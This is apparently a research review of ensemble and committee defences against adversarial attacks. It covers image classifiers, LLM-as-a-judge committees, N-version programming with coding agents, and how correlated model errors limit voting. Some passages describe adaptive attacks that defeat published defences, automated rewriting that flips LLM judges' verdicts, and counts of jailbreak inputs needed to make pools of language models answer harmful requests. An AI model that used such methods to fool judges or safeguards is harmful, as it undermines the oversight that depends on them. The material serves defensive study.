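| Method, with adversarial training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
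|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| LAFED | 86.94% | 49.24% | 46.04% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| CEAT | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

LAFED pushes apart the members' internal representations, and FASTEN reuses information from earlier stages of training. With adversarial training, DVERGE does better than TRS, the reverse of the order in the *TRS* paper, so the ranking depends on the budget and on how researchers add adversarial training. ADP loses almost ten points between PGD and AutoAttack, while DVERGE loses fewer than five, so a short PGD attack still overstates the robustness of ADP more than that of the others.

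CEAT uses disagreement in a different way. When it trains member *a*, it looks at how differently the other two members, *b* and *c*, rate the correct class on an attacked image. It then adds the loss

$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x) - h_c(\tilde x)|}\;\|f_a(\tilde x) - f_a(x)\|^2$$

where *x̃* is the attacked version of *x*, and *h*ᵦ and *h*꜀ are the probabilities that *b* and *c* give the correct class. The second factor is small when member *a* gives the attacked and clean images similar scores. The first makes this matter most when *b* and *c* disagree, because member *a* then has the deciding influence on the ensemble's answer. CEAT thus does not reward disagreement but uses it to find images close to the ensemble's boundary, and trains the remaining member harder on them.

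As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained the three networks on attacks against the whole ensemble, with no term to make them differ. This baseline was 56.36% accurate under PGD, higher than any of the six earlier methods in their table, which raises doubts about diversity training as a whole. Adding CEAT's loss improved each of the earlier methods, but none of the combinations exceeded 48.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 51.75% of CEAT alone.

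The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training networks to differ, because the methods also use different optimisers and vary in whether they train on attacks against each member or the whole ensemble. For example, ADP, GAL and TRS used one optimiser for all three networks, which Li and colleagues think hurt their results. Still, the baseline shows that three networks can get most of CEAT's robustness without being trained to differ.

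Replacing the three ResNet-20s with ResNets of different depths, or adding a fourth ResNet-20, raised CEAT's AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

### Ensembles against a single larger model

An ensemble of three networks uses three times the computation of one, so a fair test would compare it with a single network three times as large. Li and colleagues compare ensembles only with other ensembles. The leading single model on RobustBench is far more accurate than CEAT under AutoAttack, but it is also much larger and was trained on much more data, so the difference doesn't show that one large network makes better use of the same computation.

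The best evidence for ensembles comes from boosting, which adds members one at a time and trains each to correct the weaknesses of those before it. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) choose members to increase how far the correct class's score exceeds the others on attacked images. They report that their ensembles were more robust than both other ensembles and large single networks trained in the usual way.

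They also re-tested an earlier defence made of two models. An attack better matched to how that defence worked reduced its accuracy by more than a third, from the reported 60.72% to 37.37%. Unlike ADP, the defence kept some robustness.

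## Tests of voting, rejection and combined defences

Some defences rely less on training ensemble members to differ than on the rule that combines them, or on joining defences of different kinds. The hope is that one component will catch an altered image that gets past another. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations. They attacked each one with full knowledge of its components, and searched for the smallest change that worked instead of using a fixed perturbation budget.

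### Three combinations of weak defences

Feature squeezing runs one network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It flags the image if any two of the three outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy, but only against attackers who did not know about the defence.

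He et al. followed the network's gradients on each image and its smoothed copy together. Rounding the colours leaves no useful gradient, so they restarted the search from many random points and kept the altered images that also passed the colour-rounding check. They succeeded on every image.

The second combination, by Abbasi and Gagné, has two specialist networks for each class. One learns to separate the class from those that attacks most often confuse it with, and the other handles the remaining classes. A generalist network covers all ten classes. The ensemble is fully confident only if the generalist and every specialist trained on the winning class agree. An attack by He and colleagues minimised the sum of all these networks' losses and again succeeded on every image.

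The third combination uses three detectors that different groups designed separately, and rejects an image if any of them flags it. The table gives the average L2 length of the changes that defeated each combination.

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest single part | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
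| Specialists and generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | not applicable | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing as a whole appears easier to fool than its colour reduction alone. That is hardly possible, so the search against colour reduction probably missed adversarial examples closer to the original images. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the defence's outputs varied less on the altered images than on the originals (an average score of 0.168 against 0.225).

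The 81% increase probably overstates the specialists' advantage. The attack on them targeted randomly chosen wrong labels, while the 1.38 figure seems to come from attacks that accepted any wrong label. When the random label was one that attacks commonly produce for that digit, the average distance was only 1.86.

The detectors raised the distance by 60%, but it was still only about a tenth of the L2 length that the usual 8/255 budget allows. He and colleagues also tested whether images that evaded one detector evaded the others. Two of the detectors are neural networks trained on adversarial examples. Images made to evade one of these evaded the other about half of the time, and evaded the third detector, which uses a statistical estimate of normal activity, more than 90% of the time. Although the detectors were developed separately, the third therefore adds almost no protection against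 an attacker who can evade either of the others.

### Why a vote is hard to attack by gradient

A majority vote counts labels, and a network's label changes only at its decision boundary. Almost everywhere else, a tiny change to the pixels doesn't change the count, so the gradient of the vote is zero and an attacker can't use it to decide how to alter the image. The attacker has to replace the vote with a smooth function, usually the average of the members' scores, which Tramèr and colleagues had used to break an earlier voting ensemble.

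Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) showed in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* how misleading that choice can be. They combined three CIFAR-10 networks, each adversarially trained by a different method. One used the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and the other two used later variants, TRADES and MART. The best of the three, MART, had a robust accuracy of 54.86% at a budget of 0.03.

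Averaging the three networks' scores gave 51.9% accuracy, lower than MART alone. On the images made to fool the average, the PGD network was right 48.8% of the time and the other two about 66%. The PGD network was wrong by a wide enough margin to outweigh the other two, which were often still right, a failure that voting prevents.

An attack through the average is therefore a poor test of a vote, because it can use most of its budget to make one member very wrong while the other two outvote it. Devvrit and colleagues designed a better attack that, at each step, targets the member giving the correct label with the least confidence, until the majority is wrong. The table shows the accuracy of three voting ensembles under both attacks, each of which uses the two strongest parts of AutoAttack.

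| Members | Attack through the average | Attack on the weakest correct member |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 58.85% | 54.9% |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 64.95% | 56.03% |
| One PGD, one MART, one TRADES | 65.22% | 57.32% |

The attack through the average overstates the accuracy of the mixed ensemble by eight points and that of the three similar networks by four. It therefore also exaggerates the benefit of diversity, which appears to add 6.4 points in the first column and 2.4 in the second.

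Averaging the members' scores sometimes works better than voting. With three TRADES networks, averaging gave 56.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.9% for voting. Voting seems to help mainly when one member is much weaker than the others.

The 57.32% is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because Devvrit and colleagues report accuracy for each attack separately, and an attacker could try them all on every image. They also attacked every pair of members, since fooling any two decides the vote, but they used only a weaker, basic method, which left accuracy at 60.59%. An attack that uses no gradients did worse than the gradient attacks, leaving 62.57%. This is reassuring, because the gradient-free attack should have done better if the gradients had been useless.

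From a pool of seven adversarially trained networks, the best vote of three reached 59.84%, about 2.2 points above the best single network (57.6%) but with three times the computation. Devvrit and colleagues chose candidate ensembles by making adversarial examples on individual networks and counting how many a majority of each ensemble classified correctly. This ranking agreed only moderately with the ensembles' accuracy under direct attack (a rank correlation of about 0.5), so transfer between members is a usable but rough guide to an ensemble's joint vulnerability.

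### Rejecting inputs when members disagree

Three years after the attack on the specialists, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) published a revised version of the ensemble in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*. It rejects an image when the ensemble's confidence is 0.5 or lower. With ten classes, there are up to 20 specialists and one generalist, and in the full set of 21 networks, eleven cover any given class. If all eleven choose that class, the ensemble averages only their outputs, which usually gives high confidence, and otherwise it averages all 21.

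A single holdout is then enough for a rejection. Ten networks can contribute a probability of at most 1 each. The holdout prefers another class and so contributes at most ½, and the ten networks that don't know the class contribute nothing. The confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{10 + \tfrac12}{21} = 0.5$$

The rule therefore amounts to unanimity among eleven networks.

Abbasi and colleagues first tested the specialists on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks generated on a separate network. They compared the specialists with a single network and with five ordinary networks, each of which also rejected low-confidence images.

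| Defence | Attacked images accepted with a wrong label | Clean images mislabelled or wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 59.4% | 12.1% |
| Five ordinary networks | 36.6% | 18.5% |
| Specialists and generalist | 25.7% | 21.3% |

Compared with one network, the specialists stopped an extra 34 attacks in every 100 and failed on an extra nine clean images.

White-box attacks on the CIFAR-10 specialists succeeded at most 34% of the time, but they used only two to ten steps. The ten-step version was weak: on MNIST, it failed on a third of the digits even against a single undefended network. In a more demanding test, Abbasi and colleagues made 100 adversarial digits using a second specialist ensemble trained in the same way. The defence accepted 26 of them, although some of these were distorted enough to confuse a person. An attacker with access to the defended networks themselves should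 do better, as He and colleagues did against the earlier version.

Another way to create disagreement is to give each network its own view of the image. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) introduced BUZz, in which each network first applies its own secret transformation, such as enlarging the image and changing its pixel values linearly. The ensemble assigns a class only when all the networks agree. The inputs on which they disagree form a "buffer zone" between the classes, and an attacker has to move the image all the way across it. This is meant to widen the margin without moving any network's boundary.

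To weigh security against accuracy, they combine two quantities. If a network without a defence has clean accuracy *p*, the defence costs γ of it, and an attack succeeds on a share α of the images that the defence would otherwise get right, then the share it still handles properly under attack is

$$(p - \gamma)(1 - \alpha)$$

Rejecting an attacked image counts as handling it properly. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, where *p* is 93%, under the most successful black-box attack on each defence. The last column follows from the formula.

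| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (γ) | Attacks that succeed (α) | Handled properly under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks of different architectures | 7 points | 37% | 54% |
| BUZz, two networks | 7 points | 32% | 58% |
| BUZz, four networks | 12 points | 14% | 70% |
| BUZz, eight networks | 17 points | 7% | 71% |
| One network, rejecting below 95% confidence | 7 points | 23% | 66% |
| One network, rejecting below 99% confidence | 14 points | 11% | 70% |

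Going from four networks to eight halves the attacker's success rate, but the larger ensemble also refuses or misclassifies more clean images, which cancels almost all of the benefit. A single ordinary network that rejects uncertain answers does about as well as the ensembles. In this test, most of the protection seems to come from refusing doubtful inputs, however the defence identifies them. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues prefer several networks because a confidence threshold on one network gave less security on Fashion-MNIST, and because an attacker can aim for high confidence.

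These figures also depend on the transformations staying secret. The attacker had the whole training set and unlimited queries, but had to work through a surrogate network. Mahmood and colleagues later included BUZz in their comparison of black-box defences, and note that its original evaluation covered an attacker of only one strength.

Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, tested a published defence against an attacker who knows its transformations. The defence combines up to 72 networks, each trained on images transformed in a different way. Some transformations, such as shifts, flips and rotations, can be undone exactly. For these, they perturbed the transformed image and then reversed the transformation. PGD attacks made on one such network fooled another 59.71% of the time on average, and attacking a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy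 to 32.64%. Adding up the perturbations for all the members reduced it further.

Networks whose inputs were irreversibly altered, such as by compression or heavy filtering, did better. Their ensembles kept an accuracy of about 50% under PGD, whichever rule combined them, though adding more of these networks barely improved robustness. Liao and colleagues could not map changes back through these alterations, so they had to use transferred attacks, which may explain part of the networks' advantage. The enlargements in BUZz discard little detail, so an attacker who learned them could probably map changes back through them.

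Verification ensembles protect one network by checking its inputs and outputs. XEnsemble, described in Wei and Liu's *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020), cleans each input in several ways to remove adversarial changes. It then compares the protected network's answer with those of other networks, chosen because they tend to fail on different inputs. It tries to repair an attacked image and flags the image if the repair fails. Wei and Liu also use it to reject pictures that belong to none of the classes, such as a mobile phone shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and report high success on both tasks. The eleven attacks in their evaluation optimise the image against the protected network. Feature squeezing also did well against such attacks, before He and colleagues included its filters in the search for adversarial images.

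### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a committee largely out of one network. Their defence has three parts.

The network receives four versions of the picture at once, with widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all scaled back up to the same size. The versions also differ by random noise, small shifts and slight changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which moves constantly and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

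The second part uses a small linear classifier on each of several layers to predict the label from that layer's activity. When an attack changed the prediction at the final layer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on an early layer likewise had little effect on predictions from the middle and late layers. The layers thus resemble ensemble members that rarely share adversarial examples, although these experiments attacked only one layer at a time.

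A rule named CrossMax combines the predictions. Let *Z*ᵢ꜀ be the score that predictor *i* gives to class *c*. CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest score, and then each class's highest remaining score:

$$Z'_{ic} = Z_{ic} - \max_{k} Z_{ik}, \qquad Z''_{ic} = Z'_{ic} - \max_{j} Z'_{jc}$$

The final score of a class is the median of its *Z*″ values over separate networks, or the third-highest value over the layers of one network. One predictor with an extreme score can no longer decide the result. In the earlier example of three models and an altered image of a cat, CrossMax gives "dog", as a majority vote does. For ten ordinary ResNet-18s under a budget of 4/255, CrossMax raised accuracy from 4% to 22%.

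A ResNet-152 that took each image at four resolutions, with no other defence, reached 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Combining predictions from its layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to 72%, though this last figure comes from only 128 images and has a margin of error of about eight points. On CIFAR-100 the full combination reached 48%, five points above the best published result. None of these networks had adversarial training. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which is encouraging because they tend to do so on robust networks.

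### Gradient masking and the re-test

A defence masks its gradients when the gradient at an image doesn't help an attack find the nearest adversarial examples. The decision boundary may be just as close, but an attack that follows the gradient fails to reach it, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. A majority vote is an extreme case, since its gradient is zero. The version of AutoAttack for defences that use randomness consists of two gradient attacks, so masking can make both fail.

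Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking with two existing checks. They plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image and found it full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the defence's randomness. They also replaced the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time.

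CrossMax contributes to the problem because a class's score depends on whichever layer ranks third. A small change to the image can put another layer in third place, so the gradient may change abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this switching as an obstacle for attackers, but it only makes the model's errors harder to find and does not remove them.

Zhang and colleagues got round it by replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that smoother version, and testing the resulting images on the full defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise. The table gives the defence's accuracy on 100 test images as they strengthened the attack.

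| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Averaging worked well as a substitute for the vote here, where the voters are layers of a single network and depend on one another. It worked badly against the voting ensemble of Devvrit and colleagues, in which one weak member absorbed most of the attack. An attacker can't be sure in advance which substitute will work, so a fair evaluation has to try several.

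The first version of the re-test had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. Fort discovered it, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. They apply to single networks trained with the released code, and the remaining 11% is at most a small improvement on a normally trained network. The re-test did not include the combination of three networks behind the 72% claim, so these results do not show how far its accuracy would fall. However, its members are of the same kind, and it uses the same rule.

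Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognisable perturbations are poor evidence of robustness. Some of their successful attacks looked like the target class, and an earlier defence with similarly interpretable gradients had also proved weak.

### Committees of language-model judges

Developers often use one language model as a judge to grade another's answers, and an attacker can manipulate an answer to raise its grade. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, describes an evaluation of 12 models under 15 attacks in which judges were vulnerable across tasks and model families. The wording of the judge's instructions alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An obvious remedy is to have a committee of different models grade each answer.

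Even without an attacker, such committees contain much less independent judgement than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

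$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The measured φ was 0.391, so nine judges count as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The expression that gives these figures also appears under the square root in the formula for a committee of flat boundaries, with the cosine between fooling directions in place of φ, so correlation limits both committees in the same way.

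The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. A committee that required unanimity would therefore have refused 68% of the questions and still got one in eleven of its answers wrong. Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree on, so the refusal rate should be lower on easier material.

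Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested single judges and committees against an automated search that rewrites the text to be graded. The attack changed the verdict of the most vulnerable single judge, Gemma-3-4B, 73.8% of the time. The rate was 39.4% for a committee of three different models, 26.8% for five and 19.3% for seven.

Comparing the committees with the weakest judge makes the gain look larger than it is. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had a rate of 42.9% on its own, so the committee of three was not measurably better than a good single judge. The committee of seven more than halved that rate. Maloyan tentatively suggests that this is because attacks transfer only partially between models with different architectures. If so, committees could offer less protection against a search optimised to change their combined verdict, because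 it would favour manipulations that work on most members.

*RoPoLL* (2026), which studies how to combine judges' scores when some are corrupted, reports typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges. It also shows that once a majority of judges is corrupted, no rule can recover the correct score without further knowledge of how the corrupted judges behave. Because every judge reads the same text, one manipulated answer that works on most of them is enough to reach that limit.

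### Designs that withstood adaptive attack

Of the image defences, only the vote of adversarially trained networks kept most of its measured accuracy under attacks designed for it. These networks could already resist attacks individually, and voting added two or three percentage points of accuracy. The ensembles of fragile networks did much worse. Feature squeezing and the original specialists failed on every image, as did ADP under repeated attack, and Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept an accuracy of 11% to 14%.

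The evidence on rejection is less complete. BUZz and XEnsemble may be harder to fool than their individual networks, but their results do not cover an attacker who has full access to the whole system and optimises against it. Certified unanimity holds against such an attacker on small MNIST networks, though the attacker can probably still force a rejection. To be useful, a rejection rule must also have little effect on accuracy on clean inputs, but on CIFAR-10 the settings that stopped most attacks lowered that accuracy by 12 to 17 points for BUZz.

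## Studies of whether released models fail independently

Researchers trained the members of most of the committees described so far, so they could decide how the members differed. Anyone else who wants a committee will probably build it from models that companies have released, and must hope that different developers' models fail on different inputs. In the 1980s, software engineers faced the same question of whether programs written by different people would fail on different inputs.

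### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method's advocates assumed that programs written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

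Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of the same program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

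Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. If program *i* fails at rate *p*ᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)$$

If the programs failed independently at their measured rates, at least two would fail together on about 126 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, where independence predicts about two.

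Some of the programmers made the same mistakes in geometry. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one program tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but didn't check for an angle of 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Among other explanations, they suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

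The experiment drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working without a strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that such short programs left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, and that the students had tested them before the acceptance test. A programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had shared failures with a student who had none. They added that the critics' main rival study had not tested for independence statistically. That study's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than in Knight and Leveson's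 experiment. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities had meanwhile also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

One of the critics, Michael Lyu, still described fault correlation as "a debatable topic" in a later paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, not that voting was useless. Their reply gives an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for a majority of three. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, a majority of three would have failed about once per million inputs if the programs had failed independently. Voting therefore helped a lot, but a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

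Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Knight and Leveson give the usual figure for airliners as one failure in a billion hours.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

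The programs' failures overlapped far more exactly than these totals suggest. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs in each pair had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because they computed the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent the mistake.

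Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three voting together. More than half of the 387 comes from a single bad program with 10,469 failures, which any two good programs can outvote. Without it, the average for one program is about 173, so voting helps the others much less. When two of the three programs make the mistake about circles, the vote fails on those inputs too.

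*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on a wider range of tasks, consisting of 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have achieved if failures were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. This figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. With five programs, the share of problems solved without any error rose from 88% to 91%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

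### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models also make many of the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

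| Leaderboard | Agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On HELM, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

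The random baseline makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Some wrong options on a test are usually more tempting than others, so two people answering independently would also pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for an ensemble.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, constructed a measure that covers both. Let *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) be the probabilities that two models give to option *o*. Their observed agreement *c*_obs is the average over all questions of

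$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

which is the chance that both would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *m* options, independent models would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

The measure, called CAPA, is the share of the possible extra agreement that actually occurs:

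$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two models that give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on ten-option questions would agree 50% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 75% of the time, κₚ is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so little of this trend seems to come from strong models missing only the hardest questions and choosing the same especially tempting wrong answer. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so common training methods may contribute. The study did not establish a cause, and it used only multiple-choice questions.

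The benefit of mixing models from different developers in a committee varies between studies. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 when the same model answers repeatedly, 0.52 for different models of one family and 0.47 for models of different families. By the formula Kohli used for judges, even an unlimited number of answers with these correlations would be equivalent to only about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1 independent ones, respectively. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models on estimation questions, which made 30 answers equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Models of the same family were not measurably more alike than others, and removing suspected errors in the answer key changed the shared error by only about 5%.

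Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which one.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a whole committee fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half of the time and every pair fails independently. If all three are independent together, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But if either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, they are all wrong on one question in four.

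Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition-style mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could be more than 94.8% accurate. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would account for much of the gap between the observed and predicted rates.

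### Why ordinary errors are indirect evidence about attacks

All of these studies used inputs that people wrote or a computer drew at random, none of them chosen to fool a particular model, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that will fool the model. In the committee of nine flat boundaries, errors were fully independent under random noise, but this only tripled the distance an attacker had to move the image.

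Conversely, shared errors don't prove that models are vulnerable to the same attacks. Two language models may have learned the same false claim about Colombian law and still fall to different attacks, as the two image classifiers did in the XOR example of Tramèr and colleagues.

Whether an attack transfers between models depends on the directions in which small input changes raise each model's loss, and a list of right and wrong answers does not include those directions. Demontis and colleagues found that pairs of models with more closely aligned gradients were fooled by more similar perturbations. Shared ordinary errors make shared weaknesses more plausible, since both could come from the same training data or methods, and Hsu and colleagues found such a link in decision trees. But measuring how many attacks the models in a pool share requires testing attacks on them.

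### Counting the inputs needed to compromise a pool

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how many different inputs an attacker needs to compromise a given share of a pool of models. By contrast, a transfer rate describes what one altered input does to other models, and a success rate describes attacks on one model at a time.

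Start with one image or request and a pool of *M* models. For each altered version *x*′ that the attacker may use, let *C*(*x*′) be the set of models it compromises. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) at coverage 1 − δ is

$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_V\left\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \geq (1-\delta)M\right\}$$

where *V* is a set of altered inputs and |*V*| is their number. Suppose that the best attacks on a pool of eight models are one input that compromises five of them, another that compromises two more, and a third that compromises the last. Compromising the whole pool takes three inputs, so SAR at full coverage is 3/8. At half coverage it is 1/8, because the first input is enough. If no set of inputs reaches the required coverage, SAR is set at 1.

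A committee gives one answer to each input, so an attacker who needs two different inputs to compromise all its members has not defeated a unanimity rule. A committee's security depends on how often a single input compromises enough members, which an average SAR measures only indirectly. SAR fits better where many organisations each run a different model and an attacker can try several inputs on all of them.

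The first test used three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers.

| Pool | What differs between its models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Random starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Also the sample of training images, their random distortions and the regularisation | 98.3% |
| High diversity | Also the architecture (16 convolutional networks of several designs and 4 fully connected ones) | 99.2% |

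Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attacked each pool with PGD, raising the average loss of the models that no earlier input had fooled. The high-diversity pool had a much higher SAR than the other two at a budget of 0.05 per pixel and kept its advantage at larger budgets. This agrees with the transfer studies, in which changing the random seed had the least effect and changing the architecture often had a much larger one. Some of the advantage may instead arise because the convolutional networks are individually harder to fool, which would force the attacker to use more inputs even if the models' weaknesses overlapped just as much.

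### Pools that learned from the same teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to pass on a strong model's abilities with little compute, but it could also pass on weaknesses.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested this with digits. One teacher network labelled 240,000 images, and the 20 student models of the high-diversity pool trained on those labels. The number of inputs needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. The steady success rate makes it unlikely that each student had just become easier to fool, so the drop is good evidence that the students' weaknesses had become more alike.

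They then studied language models, counting a model as compromised if it gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, as judged by another model. They tested a pool of six models and a more varied pool of eight, first in their original form, then after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and finally after further training on answers from a Claude Opus model. The table gives the average number of inputs needed per request. The last column is calculated from the paper's SAR values at the coverage for a majority, which is four of six models or five of eight.

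| Pool | Inputs to compromise every model | Inputs to compromise a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, original | 3.258 | 1.62 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 1.60 |
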